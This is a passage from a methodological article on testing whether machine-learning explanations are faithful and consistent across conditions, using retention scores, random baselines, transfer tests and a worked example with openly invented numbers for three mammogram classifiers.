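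A model's output can change a lot without changing the predicted class, so the tester may want a stricter definition of "the same decision". *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) counts two images as similar only if both the images and the model's scores for the predicted class are close. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of systems that detect network attacks, kept only small changes that preserved the predicted class and left the confidence similar. Filters like these make consistency scores easier to interpret, but they discard the cases where the decision was fragile. The tester should therefore record decision agreement before applying any filter.

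A consistency score also depends on both the model and the explainer. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) found that heatmaps from one method overlapped more for one network than for another (0.777 against 0.699), but the ranking reversed with a different method. Repeating the test with a second explainer would show whether a conclusion about the model depends on the choice of explainer.

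### Comparing explanations with random features

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show why the fourth step needs a random comparison. They keep only the words that an explanation selects and measure how much of the model's original score survives:

retention = (score with only the selected words − score with no text) ÷ (full score − score with no text)

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The two words therefore keep 0.22 of the 0.28 rise above the no-text score, a retention of 0.79. The test is then repeated with 50 random sets of words of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92 percent. When the removed words were replaced with words from other texts instead of being deleted, retention fell to 0.39 and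 the win rate to 68 percent.

Basu and Chakraborty applied this test to seven language models, four English tasks and two kinds of attribution. With deletion, the explanations did worse than random, meaning a win rate below 50 percent, in 18 of the 56 combinations, though some of these were near ties, such as one at 49.4 percent. The win rate could also depend heavily on whether words were deleted or replaced. For one Llama model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement words. They recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap as a sign of uncertainty.

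### Testing explanations under the other condition

A transfer test can use words, pixels, features or circuits. Ozechi applied a fraud detector's old explanations to its replacement, and circuit researchers run a circuit from one version of a task on another version. A tester could also insert written reasoning from one run into another and check whether the model still gives the same answer. Unrelated reasoning would serve as a control, because some models may follow almost any reasoning they receive.

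Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, ran a similar test on groups of equally accurate models, 16 that predicted house prices and 27 that predicted wine quality. When two models had different top features for the same input, the test required each model to respond more strongly to its own top feature than to the other's. SHAP gave different top features in 10 percent of comparisons on house prices and 12 percent on wine. The models failed the test in 76 percent of those cases on house prices and 66 percent on wine, close to the result for random attributions.

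Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explainer. Another possible reason is that their test doesn't match what SHAP measures. For example, at the input (0.1, 3), where both features average 0, the model 2a + b has Shapley values of 0.2 for a and 3 for b, so b is the top feature. But raising a by 0.1 increases the output by 0.2, while raising b by 0.1 increases it by only 0.1. The Shapley values are correct even though the model is more sensitive to a. A transfer test should therefore use the same faithfulness specification as the test under the original condition.

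LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every model. Spieker and colleagues caution that the models may have shared a dominant feature, or LIME may have missed differences between them. The constant explainer in the seventh step helps here. It is always perfectly consistent, and if it also does well on the faithfulness test, that test can't distinguish an informative explanation from a fixed one.

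### A worked example

Suppose a tester compares three mammogram classifiers on 200 patients, each imaged at the usual dose and at a low dose. The explainer marks one patch of each image as the reason for the decision. The tester measures faithfulness with Basu and Chakraborty's retention formula, hiding everything except the marked patch. For the transfer test, the tester instead keeps the patch marked at the other dose. The numbers below are invented. Where a cell has two values, the usual dose comes first.

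| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Consistency between reruns on the same image | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Consistency between doses, same decision | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Retention with the image's own patch | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.84 |
| Retention with the patch from the other dose | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.84 / 0.82 |
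| Retention with a random patch | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 |

The three models have the same decision agreement and equally low consistency between doses. Explanations differ by only 0.06 to 0.08 between reruns but by 0.60 between doses, so the explainer's randomness accounts for little of the shift.

For Model A, the marked patches preserve hardly more of the score than random patches do. The explainer is probably wrong at both doses, and its error is probably systematic because its reruns agree. The shift in its explanations is weak evidence about the model, so the tester should try a different explainer.

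For Model B, each patch preserves most of the score at its own dose, but at the other dose it preserves little more than a random patch does. The explanations are faithful, and the model probably uses different evidence at each dose. A developer might want to know why, since the classifier could fail if the evidence it uses at low doses became unreliable.

Either patch preserves most of Model C's score at either dose. The image probably contains two signs that are each enough for the decision, and the explainer reports one at the usual dose and the other at the low dose. A better explanation would list both.

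An average of consistency and retention would hide these distinctions. Models B and C would both score about 0.62. An explainer that always marked the centre of Model B's images would have a consistency of 1 and, if it did no better than random patches, a retention of about 0.21. Its average would be about 0.60, almost the same as the faithful explanations' average.

The tester should look separately at the ten patients for whom a model's decision changed. The explanations for their cases may differ for good reason, but ten cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion about any of the models.

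### Where the diagnosis can fail

Model A's explainer might still be right. If the classifier needs two signs together, as the AND model does, a patch with only one of them preserves little of the score even though that sign is essential. A tester who gets low retention should therefore also remove the patch and check whether the score falls before concluding that the explainer is wrong.

Model B might be applying the same rule at both doses. Suppose it relies on a lesion's jagged edge whenever the edge is visible, but grain hides the edge at the low dose. The patch with the edge would then fail in the low-dose image even though the rule hadn't changed. Szandala and Raczkowski faced the same problem with graphs, where a missing connection loses all its importance whether or not the model still relies on such connections. To correct for this, they divided a connection's importance by how often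 it was present. A tester with mammograms could check whether the marked sign is still visible in the second image.

Model C's mechanism could have changed even though it transfers well. When the two-cue model's cues are nearly tied, either one alone preserves almost all of the score, so a test that only changes the input would not distinguish them, even if a different cue sets the score each time. To find out which cue the model used, a researcher would have to intervene on its internal steps, as in circuit experiments.

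In a redundant image, even random patches may preserve most of the model's score. If they preserved 80 percent, a marked patch that preserved 86 percent would be only weak evidence of faithfulness, and good transfer would be unsurprising.

The averages can also mix several causes. If half the patients behaved like Model B's and half like Model C's, average retention would be about 0.85 with the image's own patch and 0.54 with the other dose's patch, even if no patient had a transfer score near 0.54. Plotting each patient's scores would show the two groups.
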